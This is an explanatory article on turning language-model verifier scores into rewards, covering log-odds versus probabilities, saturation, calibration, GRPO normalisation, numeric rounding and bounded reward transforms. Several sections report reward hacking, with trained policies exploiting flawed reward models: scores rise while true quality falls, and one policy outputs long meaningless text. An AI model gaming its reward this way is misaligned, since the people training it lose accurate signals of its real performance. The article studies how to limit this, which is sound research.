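# Saturated and graded verifier scores as rewards: probabilities, log-odds and temperature scaling

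## Verifier scores and how they are used

A verifier is a model that judges whether a response is correct or meets a stated criterion. Today it is usually a large language model, and the responses it judges usually come from another one. Verifier scores have two uses. In reranking, a model generates N candidate answers to one question, and the answers are ranked by their scores, often just to select the best one (best-of-N). In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward, and training makes the model, called the policy, more likely to produce high-reward responses.

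Some questions need no verifier of this kind, because a few lines of code can check the answer by comparing two numbers or running a program against its tests. But Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that simple rules could check the answers to only 60.3% of real mathematical exam questions, and to 45.4% of a set of exam questions drawn from many subjects. A person or a model has to read the other answers.

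### Reading a score off a language model

A language model computes a raw number, a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) turned a language model into a verifier. They gave it a problem and a candidate solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and trained it to continue with "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after wrong ones. Many practitioners skip the training and prompt an off-the-shelf model, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge.

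A score can come from the verdict the model prints or from the probability of "Yes" just before it prints one. Zhang and colleagues used the probability because it reflects the verifier's confidence as well as its verdict. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up the probabilities of all tokens that spell "yes", do the same for "no", and take the "yes" share of the total. They describe the printed verdict as a "one-bit degradation" of that share.

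The log-odds, D, are the verifier's logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no". D can be any real number, and its sign gives the verdict. The conversion from logits to probabilities divides everything by the same total, which cancels in a comparison of two tokens, so D also equals log P(yes) − log P(no). Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define their judge's score in this second form. The verdict probability, p, is the sigmoid of the log-odds:

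p = 1 / (1 + exp(−D))

This is the same "yes" share that Gulati and Wunder compute, written in terms of D.

A temperature, T, is a positive number that divides the log-odds before the sigmoid, giving 1 / (1 + exp(−D/T)). Values above 1 pull the probability towards one half and values below 1 push it towards 0 or 1. The verdict stays the same, since dividing by a positive number cannot change the sign of D. (Policies have a sampling temperature too, which controls how varied their responses are. T always means the verifier's.)

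| D | p | Gain in p from one more unit of D | p at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.23 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 | 0.622 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.011 | 0.731 |
| 8 | 0.99966 | 0.0002 | 0.881 |
| 12 | 0.999994 | 0.000004 | 0.953 |

The probability rises by 0.48 between D = 0 and D = 4, but by only about 0.0003 between D = 8 and D = 12, an equal distance in log-odds. The pattern is symmetric for negative D, where the probability approaches 0. Saturation refers to these two end regions, where large changes in log-odds hardly change the probability.

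Values that large are common. Fan and colleagues had Mistral-7B judge responses against individual criteria with known labels, then compared its average score for responses that met a criterion with its average for those that did not. The gap averaged 21.95 in log-odds. After the sigmoid, the average gap was 0.7071, almost the same as the 0.7068 that remained when each score was reduced to a yes or no.

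### Calibration and overconfidence

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate. For example, about eighty of a hundred predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the image and text classifiers of that time mostly failed this test. Their 110-layer network that sorted images into a hundred classes had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 16.5 percentage points. Fitting a single temperature on held-out examples cut the gap to 1.3 percentage points.

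The usual training loss explains much of the overconfidence. For an example whose right answer is "yes", the loss is log(1 + exp(−D)), which gets smaller as D grows and never reaches zero. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by making every logit larger, so training keeps raising confidence after there is little left to learn about the labels. Guo and colleagues found that late in training, error on unseen images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images got worse. They did not claim to have proved the cause, but a verifier trained on "Yes" and "No" labels minimises the same kind of loss, so it may become overconfident for the same reason.

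Prompted judges are also overconfident. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that the confidence of current judges significantly overstates how often they are right. The size of the error can depend on the kind of question. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured a small model that chooses among listed options. On questions with eleven or more options, its mean confidence was 0.947 and its accuracy was 72.2%, while on questions with three to five options it was slightly underconfident. Using one temperature for all questions raised the overall calibration error from 0.073 to 0.173, because no single T can correct overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others. The test items were synthetic and labelled by another model, so the exact figures may not hold for other data.

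Saturation and overconfidence are different, though they often occur together. A verifier that is nearly always right on easy arithmetic should give probabilities near 1, which makes it both saturated and calibrated. The problem is confident errors, which are wrong verdicts with probabilities near 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a solution to a school problem about streaming subscriptions overlooks the word "each" and gets the wrong total, but a conventionally trained verifier scores it 0.999 (log-odds of about 6.9). *VERDI* (2026) also notes that a judge's token probability can stay near 1.0 when the judge is wrong. Errors in general are not rare on harder material. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) had language models check whether notes in an AI agent's memory followed from its past conversations, and the models accepted 59 to 89% of the notes that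 did not.

p is harder to interpret when the verifier writes out its reasoning before its verdict, because the last token mostly copies a conclusion the text has already reached. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that in such judges, the probabilities at the verdict token could not show whether another verdict had been a serious possibility. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by sampling 32 separate lines of reasoning and averaging the probability of "Yes" over them, so that disagreement among the samples affects the score. On one flawed algebra solution, this average was 0.438, while the conventional verifier's score was 0.827.

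### Reranking

Choosing among candidates depends only on the order of their scores. Gulati and Wunder state that when a reviewer can check a fixed number of answers and takes the lowest-scoring ones, any strictly increasing transformation of the score selects the same answers. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, with or without a temperature, so in exact arithmetic D, p and p at T = 4 all pick the same best-of-N winner, even when p is saturated.

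In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, so every p above roughly 0.998 rounds to exactly 1. This happens when the log-odds D is above about 6.2, so responses with log-odds of 8 and 12 tie. With 32-bit numbers, it happens above about D = 17. Keeping the log-odds instead of p avoids these ties.

The printed verdict is the coarsest rounding of the verifier's probability. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) compares bare yes/no verdicts with scores that include the verdict token's probability, using best-of-N selection for an image generator. Including the probability raised accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their descriptions, from 74.7% to 80.5%. Two other verifiers gained 3.5 and 2.5 points from the same change. Graded scales can also produce ties. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a judge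 that printed whole numbers from 1 to 5 gave tied scores in 88 of 100 comparisons.

Knowing the order of scores is also not enough when they are added together, as they are when a rubric (a list of criteria) has one verdict per criterion. Converting log-odds to probabilities with the sigmoid preserves the order of responses on each criterion but can reverse the order of their totals. Suppose response A has log-odds of 12 and −1 on two criteria and response B has 3 and 3. A has the higher total in log-odds, 11 to 6, but B has the higher total in probabilities, 1.91 to 1.27.

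Fan and colleagues compared the three kinds of score by counting the groups of candidates that each ranked entirely correctly. With Mistral-7B as judge on the PointRubric dataset, log-odds ranked 75.3% of groups correctly, probabilities 74.6% and binary verdicts 31.4%. The measure counts a tie between unequal candidates as a failure, which heavily penalizes binary verdicts. Probabilities and verdicts had nearly identical average gaps, but the small differences between probabilities that remain after the sigmoid were enough to rank candidates almost as well as log-odds did.

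### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the sizes of the differences matter as well as the order. The standard method is the policy gradient. The policy writes a response, the response earns a reward, and the update changes the policy's parameters so as to raise the probability of that response in proportion to the reward. Su and colleagues give the formula for the case where the whole response counts as one action:

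∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

J is the average reward, x the prompt, y a response, and π(y | x) the probability that the policy writes y. The gradient of log π(y | x) points in the direction that makes y more likely, and the reward r multiplies this gradient. Doubling a response's reward therefore doubles its contribution to the gradient of J.

Raw rewards make for noisy updates, so practical methods first subtract a baseline, some estimate of what the policy would have earned anyway. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to supply that estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. For each question the policy writes a group of responses (64 in that work), and each response receives a group-normalised advantage, which takes the place of the reward in the update:

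advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO makes responses that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. It also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model.

Many users run GRPO on binary rewards. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, a response earns 1 if its answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then produces larger advantages for questions that the policy nearly always or nearly never gets right. If four responses in a group of eight are correct, each of them has an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight earn the same reward, their advantages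 are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Learning therefore depends heavily on the reward variance, meaning how much rewards differ across the responses the policy is likely to write to one prompt.

### The binary and the soft reward

Su and colleagues define the two rewards usually used as a starting point. Their verifier receives the question, an expert-written reference answer, and only the final step of the policy's response. They prompt it to output YES if the two answers match, and NO if they do not or if the solution is unclear or incomplete. The binary reward is 1 when the sampled verdict is yes and 0 otherwise. The soft reward is P(yes) when the verdict is yes and 1 − P(no) when it is no. If P(yes) and P(no) sum to 1, the soft reward equals P(yes) in both cases. An output that is neither verdict gets a reward of 0.

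Because the verifier samples its verdict, the binary reward equals 1 with probability p, and its average over many samples is the soft reward. Sampling adds noise when p is near one half but almost none when p is saturated. If the verifier instead always prints its more likely verdict, the reward jumps from 0 to 1 at D = 0, which is the binary score in Fan and colleagues' comparison. Su and colleagues also normalise their rewards over the training batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and they set the result to zero when all the rewards are equal.

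Normalising of this kind cancels any constant that one adds to the rewards and any positive factor by which one multiplies them. What remains is the shape of the function that turned log-odds into rewards. Take a group of four responses with log-odds of 12, 8, 4 and −4. GRPO would assign these advantages:

| D | Binary (step at 0) | p | p at T = 4 | D itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +0.58 | +0.59 | +0.92 | +1.18 |
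| 8 | +0.58 | +0.59 | +0.65 | +0.51 |
| 4 | +0.58 | +0.55 | +0.09 | −0.17 |
| −4 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.65 | −1.52 |

The temperature T moves the reward between the two outer columns. As T shrinks towards zero, the sigmoid approaches the binary step. As T grows, the sigmoid becomes nearly linear over the range of the data, and the advantages approach those of the raw log-odds. Dividing D by 4 without the sigmoid would not change the advantages, since normalisation removes the factor.

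The verifier gives the third response a 98% chance of being correct. The first three rewards make this response more likely, but the log-odds reward makes it less likely because its competitors scored even higher. Whether that distinction is useful depends on what the gap between log-odds of 4 and 12 means. It might reflect how good the response is (its degree), how plainly the answer is stated, or only quirks of the verifier. Researchers therefore disagree about which function of the log-odds D should serve as the score: a step, the sigmoid, a softened or clipped sigmoid, or D itself. Some would rather change the question and ask the verifier for a grade.

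## How saturated scores weaken the learning signal

Responses with log-odds of 8 and 12 have almost the same verdict probability because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. Whether this flatness itself weakens the learning signal depends on how the training program uses the score. If the program differentiates through the verifier, calculating how a small change to the response would change its score, the flat sigmoid directly shrinks the gradient. A policy gradient method instead compares the verifier's scores for finished responses, so its gradient shrinks only when those scores are all similar.

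### Differentiating through the verifier

The slope of the sigmoid has a simple form:

dp/dD = p(1 − p)

The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at D = 0 and about 0.0003 at D = 8 or D = −8. By the chain rule, this slope multiplies every gradient passed back through the sigmoid. A program that adjusts a response to raise p therefore makes almost no progress from D = −8, even if some adjustment would raise D quickly.

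Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, trained networks in this way. A prover network sends a message to a verifier network, which answers a yes/no question. In one task the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign, and the prover learns to send the coordinates of a patch for the verifier to check. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover for getting a "yes", whatever the correct answer is. The messages are vectors of real numbers, so training can adjust them by tiny amounts.

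The prover's loss is −log p instead of −p, which largely solves the problem of the flat sigmoid. The slope of log p with respect to D is (1/p) × p(1 − p), which equals 1 − p. At D = −8, where the verifier firmly rejects the message, the slope of p is 0.0003 but the slope of log p is 0.9997. The gradient stays close to its maximum while the prover is failing and shrinks only once it has succeeded. Anil and colleagues say they chose the loss for this reason.

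Language models write discrete tokens, which cannot be changed by small amounts. Reinforcement learning on text therefore usually relies on the policy gradient, which treats the verifier's score as a plain number.

### What a policy gradient needs

Take one prompt, and suppose the policy has a separate logit θ(y) for every possible response y. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(y′))

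The average reward is J = Σ π(y′) r(y′). Raising θ(y) slightly increases π(y) at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and decreases the probability of each other response y′ at the rate π(y)π(y′). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

∂J/∂θ(y) = π(y) r(y) − π(y) Σ π(y′) r(y′) = π(y) (r(y) − mean reward)

This formula depends on how far a response's reward lies from the average reward of the responses the policy would write, not on the slope of the sigmoid. Averaging over all possible responses is impossible in practice, so training methods use the mean of a sampled group or some other baseline.

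Suppose the policy writes one of two responses with equal probability. If their log-odds D are 8 and −8, the sigmoid is almost flat at both points, but the rewards are still far apart, at 0.9997 and 0.0003. The gradients are +0.25 and −0.25, practically the largest that rewards between 0 and 1 can produce. If the log-odds are 12 and 8, both rewards are close to 1 and the gradients shrink to about +0.00008 and −0.00008. Using D as the reward for this second pair would give gradients of +1 and −1.

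Saturation harms a policy gradient when the verifier gives the likely responses probabilities that are all near 0 or all near 1. This happens mostly on prompts that are very hard or very easy for the policy. On prompts with a mixture of confident acceptances and rejections, probabilities carry about as much signal as binary rewards.

### Reward variance and accuracy

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this observation into a theory of training speed. They studied reward models, networks trained to score responses as people would, but their argument does not depend on where the reward comes from. They compare two properties of a reward, accuracy and variance. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward orders the same way as the true reward, which is the quality the trainers care about. Reward variance is half the average squared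 difference between the rewards of two responses that the policy writes independently to one prompt, so it measures how well the reward separates them.

Accuracy depends only on how a reward ranks the responses, so in exact arithmetic p and D have the same accuracy on any set of responses. However, their reward variances can be very different.

Their main theorem gives a minimum training time. Let V be the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time until the average reward rises by a chosen amount is at least

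C · V^(−1/3)

The bound holds for the true reward as well as the reward used in training. C depends on the chosen amount, the maximum length of a response, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the initial policy, and how sensitive the policy's logits are to its parameters. If V falls by a factor of 1,000 and C stays the same, the minimum time becomes ten times as long.

The cube root comes from splitting the responses into two sets. Responses with rewards within a distance c of the average contribute at most an amount proportional to c to the gradient. Responses with rewards further away might each contribute more, but they are rare when the variance is low, so their total contribution is at most proportional to V/c². Setting c to V^(1/3) gives both limits the same scaling, so the gradient is at most proportional to V^(1/3). A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly,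 so Razin and colleagues also show that the variance can grow only slowly when it is low. For a policy with one logit per response, their proofs give a stricter minimum time, proportional to V^(−1/2).

A second theorem shows that training on a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow. The proof constructs two reward functions. The first ranks all responses correctly but gives them nearly the same reward. The second gives a reward of 1 to a single good response and low rewards to everything else, and it ranks nearly all of the other pairs incorrectly. The second still trains the policy quickly, as long as the policy already produces the good response reasonably often. A verifier that confidently accepts every likely response resembles the first reward function, because p compresses correctly ordered log-odds into a narrow band below 1.

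The best reward also depends on the policy. A reward that singles out one excellent response is useful only to a policy that sometimes writes it, because the reward is practically constant across the responses of a policy that never does. Razin and colleagues measured this dependence with four public reward models and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one instruction-tuned and one they had fine-tuned themselves. For all four reward models, reward variance on the instruction-tuned version's responses was only about half of that on the other version's. A verifier can likewise separate one policy's responses well but saturate on another's, or start to saturate as a policy improves during training.

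These results rest on several simplifications. The theory assumes infinitely small training steps and exact gradients averaged over every possible response, while real training estimates the gradients from a few samples. The comparisons between rewards also assume a separate logit for every response, but in a real language model all responses share parameters. In principle, the policy's logits could become more sensitive to its parameters during training and make up for low reward variance. The theory also requires rewards to lie in a fixed range. This matters when comparing p with D, because multiplying a reward by c multiplies its variance by c². D has a larger variance than p partly because its values are larger, so a fair comparison has to put both on a common scale.

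### Training with a compressed reward

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward so that they could measure it exactly. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM. The models differed in how many of these comparisons involved the policy's responses, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of ranked responses. They also built a reward with perfect accuracy and low variance by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. They then put all the rewards on a common scale, using 5,000 sampled responses.

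| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| Trained on 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| Trained on 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |

The policy was trained with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt. Each prompt had two responses, so a response's advantage was its own reward minus the other's. RLOO does not divide this advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a small difference in reward produces a small advantage.

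Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models did. After one epoch, here half a pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28 with the gain in the true reward. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of that gain, with a correlation of 0.94. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse, as the policy began to exploit errors in those rewards.

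Each correlation rests on only a few rewards, and the negative correlation for accuracy is partly due to the deliberate inclusion of an accurate but compressed reward. In three experiments with the smaller Pythia-1B, the correlation between variance and the gain in the true reward ranged from 0.26 to 0.41. High variance also did not guarantee a good result. Of the four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy but was the least accurate. With the billion-parameter policies, it produced the largest gains in the training reward but not in the true reward.

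Like a saturated verifier, the compressed reward is nearly flat on some prompts and informative on others. One could also describe the experiment as training on half the prompts, since the other half contributed almost nothing. Razin and colleagues report that changing the share of compressed prompts or the factor of 0.001 did not significantly alter the trends.

The evidence is thinner for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison of public reward models with GRPO, and the best reward model again depended on the policy. With Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gain in the true reward (0.131), while the one with the highest variance produced a gain of only 0.080. But these reward models differ in accuracy as well as variance, and the GRPO runs did not include the compressed reward,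 so the results don't show how much compression alone would slow GRPO.

### Four rejected responses

To see what the division changes, suppose a prompt is so hard that the verifier rejects all four responses in a group, with log-odds of −10, −8, −6 and −4.

| D | Binary reward | p | p minus group mean | Normalised p | Normalised D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0.00005 | −0.005 | −0.69 | −1.34 |
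| −8 | 0 | 0.0003 | −0.005 | −0.66 | −0.45 |
| −6 | 0 | 0.0025 | −0.003 | −0.37 | +0.45 |
| −4 | 0 | 0.018 | +0.013 | +1.72 | +1.34 |

The binary rewards are identical, so the policy learns nothing from them. The probabilities differ, but a method that only subtracts the mean gives the best response an advantage of 0.013. If the verifier had confidently accepted that response and rejected the other three, its advantage would have been about 0.75, nearly 60 times as large. In a batch with both kinds of prompt, the group whose responses were all rejected hardly affects the update.

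The reward variance is about 0.00006 in the rejected group and 0.19 in the group with one accepted response. If every training prompt looked like the rejected group, the minimum training time in the theorem of Razin and colleagues would be about 15 times as long, with everything else equal. This compares lower bounds, so the actual slowdown could be different.

GRPO removes this difference in size by dividing the centred probabilities by their standard deviation, 0.0074, which makes the advantages as large as those of any other group. It does not restore the even spacing of the four log-odds. The best response gets a large positive advantage and the other three get negative ones. If only the best response were correct, binary rewards would give it an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. GRPO therefore reinforces the best response, which has an estimated 1.8% chance of being correct,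 almost as strongly as it would reinforce a correct one.

This happens because p is nearly equal to exp(D) when D is strongly negative. Adding 2 to the log-odds multiplies the probability by about 7.4, so the best response has a far higher probability than the rest, even though all the probabilities are tiny. Normalisation then removes any factor the probabilities have in common. If all four log-odds were lower by 10, the best response would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, but the advantages would change by less than 0.01. The pattern is reversed for four accepted responses with log-odds of 4, 6, 8 and 10, where the weakest response gets an advantage of −1.72 and the others get between +0.37 and +0.69.

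Log-odds keep the even spacing. Using them as rewards makes the response at −6 more likely, whereas using probabilities makes it less likely. A verifier temperature above 1 gives results in between. Finding out which spacing works better requires training policies.

Whether a group is flat therefore depends on normalisation. Without it, a group is flat when its rewards are close together, and saturation shrinks the group's contribution to the update. With normalisation, a group is flat only when its rewards are exactly equal. If the rewards differ at all, the advantages have their usual size, and saturation affects how they are distributed among the responses.

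Normalising over a whole batch, as Su and colleagues do, does not restore the differences within a saturated group. If the batch has a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the four rejected responses get advantages between −1.00 and −0.96. All four become less likely by nearly the same amount, so the update contains almost no information about which of them was best. Putting a whole reward model on one common scale, as in the experiments by Razin and colleagues, has the same limitation, because using one factor for all prompts cannot give more relative weight to prompts whose responses have nearly equal scores.

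### When normalisation fails

Group normalisation can only enlarge existing differences between rewards. If every reward in a group is identical, the standard deviation is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. This happens with binary rewards whenever the verifier accepts or rejects every response, but almost never happens with probabilities computed exactly.

Programs commonly add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The constant hardly matters when rewards are well separated, but it can be larger than the spread of saturated probabilities. A constant of 0.0001 reduces the advantages by about 1% in the group above, where the standard deviation is 0.0074. If the log-odds are −16, −14, −12 and −10, the standard deviation of the probabilities is only about 0.00002, and the same constant reduces the largest advantage from 1.72 to 0.27. If all four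 log-odds are another 4 units lower, the largest advantage is about 0.006, and the group has practically no effect on training. The standard deviation of the log-odds is 2.24 in all of these groups, so the constant makes no noticeable difference when the log-odds are used as rewards.

Rounding can make rewards identical before they are normalised, because bfloat16 rounds every probability with log-odds above about 6.2 to exactly 1. For example, if four accepted responses have log-odds of 7, 8, 10 and 12, using their exact probabilities as rewards in GRPO would give advantages from −1.62 to +0.88. In bfloat16, all four rewards are 1, so all four advantages are zero.

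The rounding problem is much worse near 1 than near 0, because floating-point formats space their values more finely towards zero. In bfloat16, 0.00005 and 0.0003 are still different values, so the four rejected responses keep distinct rewards, while the two best responses in the group with log-odds of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tie. For accepted responses, a program can avoid this by using −P(no) as the reward. This differs from P(yes) only by a constant, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean, and a small P(no) keeps its precision. The program has to compute P(no) directly from the logits, because if P(yes) has already been rounded to 1, subtracting it from 1 gives zero. For rejected responses, P(yes) is the better choice because P(no) rounds to 1.

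Storing the log-odds works for probabilities near both 0 and 1, though low precision can affect log-odds too. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart. If a verifier produces logits of that size in bfloat16, each can be off by up to about 0.06 before the program subtracts one from the other. These errors are small next to a log-odds gap of 2, but they can create or hide small differences.

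Small differences matter because normalisation enlarges noise along with signal. Suppose four equally good responses have log-odds of 7.9, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1, and the variation comes only from their wording. GRPO gives the highest-scoring response an advantage of about +1.4 and the lowest about −1.4, whether the reward is D or p. In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 for any difference that is large compared with the added constant.

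Razin and colleagues raise a related concern about multiplying a low-variance reward by a large number. When the true gradient is close to zero, an estimate from a few samples may be mostly noise, and a larger factor amplifies that noise too. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling the rewards did not change the trends. They suggest that scaling might work better with more accurate gradient estimates, for example from sampling more responses per prompt. More samples would reduce sampling noise, but they would not remove a verifier's consistent bias toward a certain style.

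## The case for binary and bounded rewards

Supporters of binary and bounded rewards want to avoid training on small differences between saturated scores, since some of those differences are only noise. Trainers want correct answers, and the average pass/fail reward is the share of answers that pass. A ceiling on the reward also limits how much a policy gains by pushing up a flawed verifier's score, because raising the score of a firmly accepted response adds almost nothing to the reward.

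The best-known example of a pass/fail reward is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with GRPO. The first of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned entirely from rule-based checks of its answers and code. The reward was

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

with equal weights, where the format reward was for putting the reasoning between designated tags. Over the course of training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

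DeepSeek says it did not use neural reward models on reasoning tasks because they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the policy raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model. It adds that they take a lot of computation to retrain and complicate the training process. The later DeepSeek-R1 learned from reward models on general questions, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final stage, because DeepSeek found that more steps could lead to reward hacking.

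These are reasons to prefer rules to learned verifiers, not reasons to prefer binary rewards to log-odds. Rounding a learned verifier's score to 0 or 1 does not correct its mistakes, and a policy can still learn to get a "yes" for a wrong answer. The argument for bounding the reward is about what happens once the policy has learned to do this.

### Optimisation pressure

A verifier's score reflects both the quality of a response and the verifier's own errors. Selecting the highest of many scores favours responses with large errors in their favour as well as good responses. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work this out for best-of-N. Suppose that true quality and the verifier's score both follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of ρ. The average quality of the selected response is then

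ρ × (average highest score among N) ≈ ρ √(2 ln N)

In this model a flawed verifier slows improvement but never reverses it. In Reddy M and Karmakar's experiment with short programs, however, improvement did reverse. They measured a program's true quality as the share of eight test cases it passed, while the learned verifier scored programs using only their length and the tokens and token pairs they contained. A program chosen at random scored 0.079 on true quality, and the best of 2,048, chosen by running them all, scored 0.831. With the learned verifier, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.104 by 2,048. In a second experiment with a much larger range of programs, quality levelled off instead of falling. They also trained a policy with GRPO against a fixed reward model. The reward model's scores kept rising while the reward measured by execution fell by 90%.

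A sigmoid would not have helped in the best-of-N experiments, because it leaves the order of candidates unchanged. A binary verdict would have changed the outcome, because it leaves no extreme scores to select. If a program picks at random among the accepted candidates, the quality of its choice approaches the average quality of accepted responses as N grows.

In reinforcement learning, a bound has a more direct effect. Trainers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the initial policy π₀, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

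π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training therefore multiplies the ratio of the higher-scoring response's probability to the lower-scoring one's by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this factor can't exceed exp(1/β), however badly the verifier errs. Log-odds rewards are unbounded, so the factor has no upper limit. The table gives the factor for β = 1.

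| Log-odds of the two responses | Reward D | Reward p | Reward log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 and −4 | 2,981 | 1.02 | 2,927 |
| −4 and 4 | 2,981 | 2.62 | 54.6 |
| 4 and 12 | 2,981 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

A larger β would shrink all the factors for log-odds, but they would remain equal, so the policy would gain as much by improving an accepted response as by turning a rejection into an acceptance.

### Flattening high scores on purpose

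The reward log p in the last column comes from an argument by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They want the trained policy to write responses in proportion to π₀(y | x) · P(good)^(1/β), where P(good) is the probability that people would call the response good. Comparing this with the formula for π* shows that exp(r) has to equal P(good), so the reward must be log P(good). For a verifier trained on yes/no labels, that is

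r = log σ(D) = log p

where σ is the sigmoid. This is also the objective that Anil and colleagues gave their prover, steep for rejected responses and nearly flat for accepted ones. It has a ceiling at 0 but no floor.

Wang and colleagues worked mainly with reward models trained on comparisons. The scores of such models mean something only relative to other responses to the same prompt, so they define a good response as one that people would prefer to a reference response:

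r_new = log σ(r − r_ref)

Suppose two responses beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. With β = 1, training on the raw score raises the second response's probability relative to the first by a factor of 10, while training on the transformed score raises it by a factor of 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that a reader would hardly notice the difference between the responses if the reference is already good, and that the reward model probably cannot detect it reliably.

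They tested this by training a small PaLM 2 model with PPO, separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. For helpfulness, the reference was the estimated 85th percentile of the initial policy's scores on the prompt. For harmlessness, it was a stock refusal. At every level of drift from the initial policy, two other models judged the policy trained on the transformed reward to be better. It also relied less on two shortcuts that the raw reward encouraged, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and the log-sigmoid without a reference made the results worse. (Wang and colleagues also add up log-sigmoids to combine several criteria.)

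Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, bound the reward on both sides. Their method, Preference as Reward or PAR, uses

r_new = σ(r − r_ref)

which is the estimated probability that the response beats the reference. They argue that a reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. The policy starts out as the model that wrote the reference responses, so r − r_ref starts near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. The slope then falls as the scores rise.

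Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, using a reward model that was right on about 70% of held-out comparisons. In their first tests, lowering the ceiling on the raw reward raised the policy's win rate against its initial version, as did strengthening the drift penalty. They then compared several ways of transforming the reward. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, after one epoch of training. Another model judged the responses, and the win rates are adjusted for length.

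| Reward | Win rate against initial policy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised with running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one deviation around running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid of Wang and colleagues | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The initial policy's answers had an average length of 899. The policy trained on raw scores wrote long, often meaningless text. When asked for slides about microchips in aerospace, for example, it produced a string of technical and architectural words.

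A bound alone was not enough, since the clipped reward failed completely. The clipping limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling may have risen with the policy's scores. Simple rescaling did almost as well as PAR for one epoch, but its win rate declined in the second while PAR's held steady. The log-sigmoid left the policy slightly worse than it started, a much poorer result than Wang and colleagues reported with other models and data.

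Fu and colleagues also checked how well the preference probabilities matched the judge's verdicts. The two agreed well up to a probability of about 0.8, a log-odds of only 1.4, but the relationship weakened above that. Higher scores from this reward model therefore gave little information about quality. A more accurate verifier's scores might stay informative at higher values.

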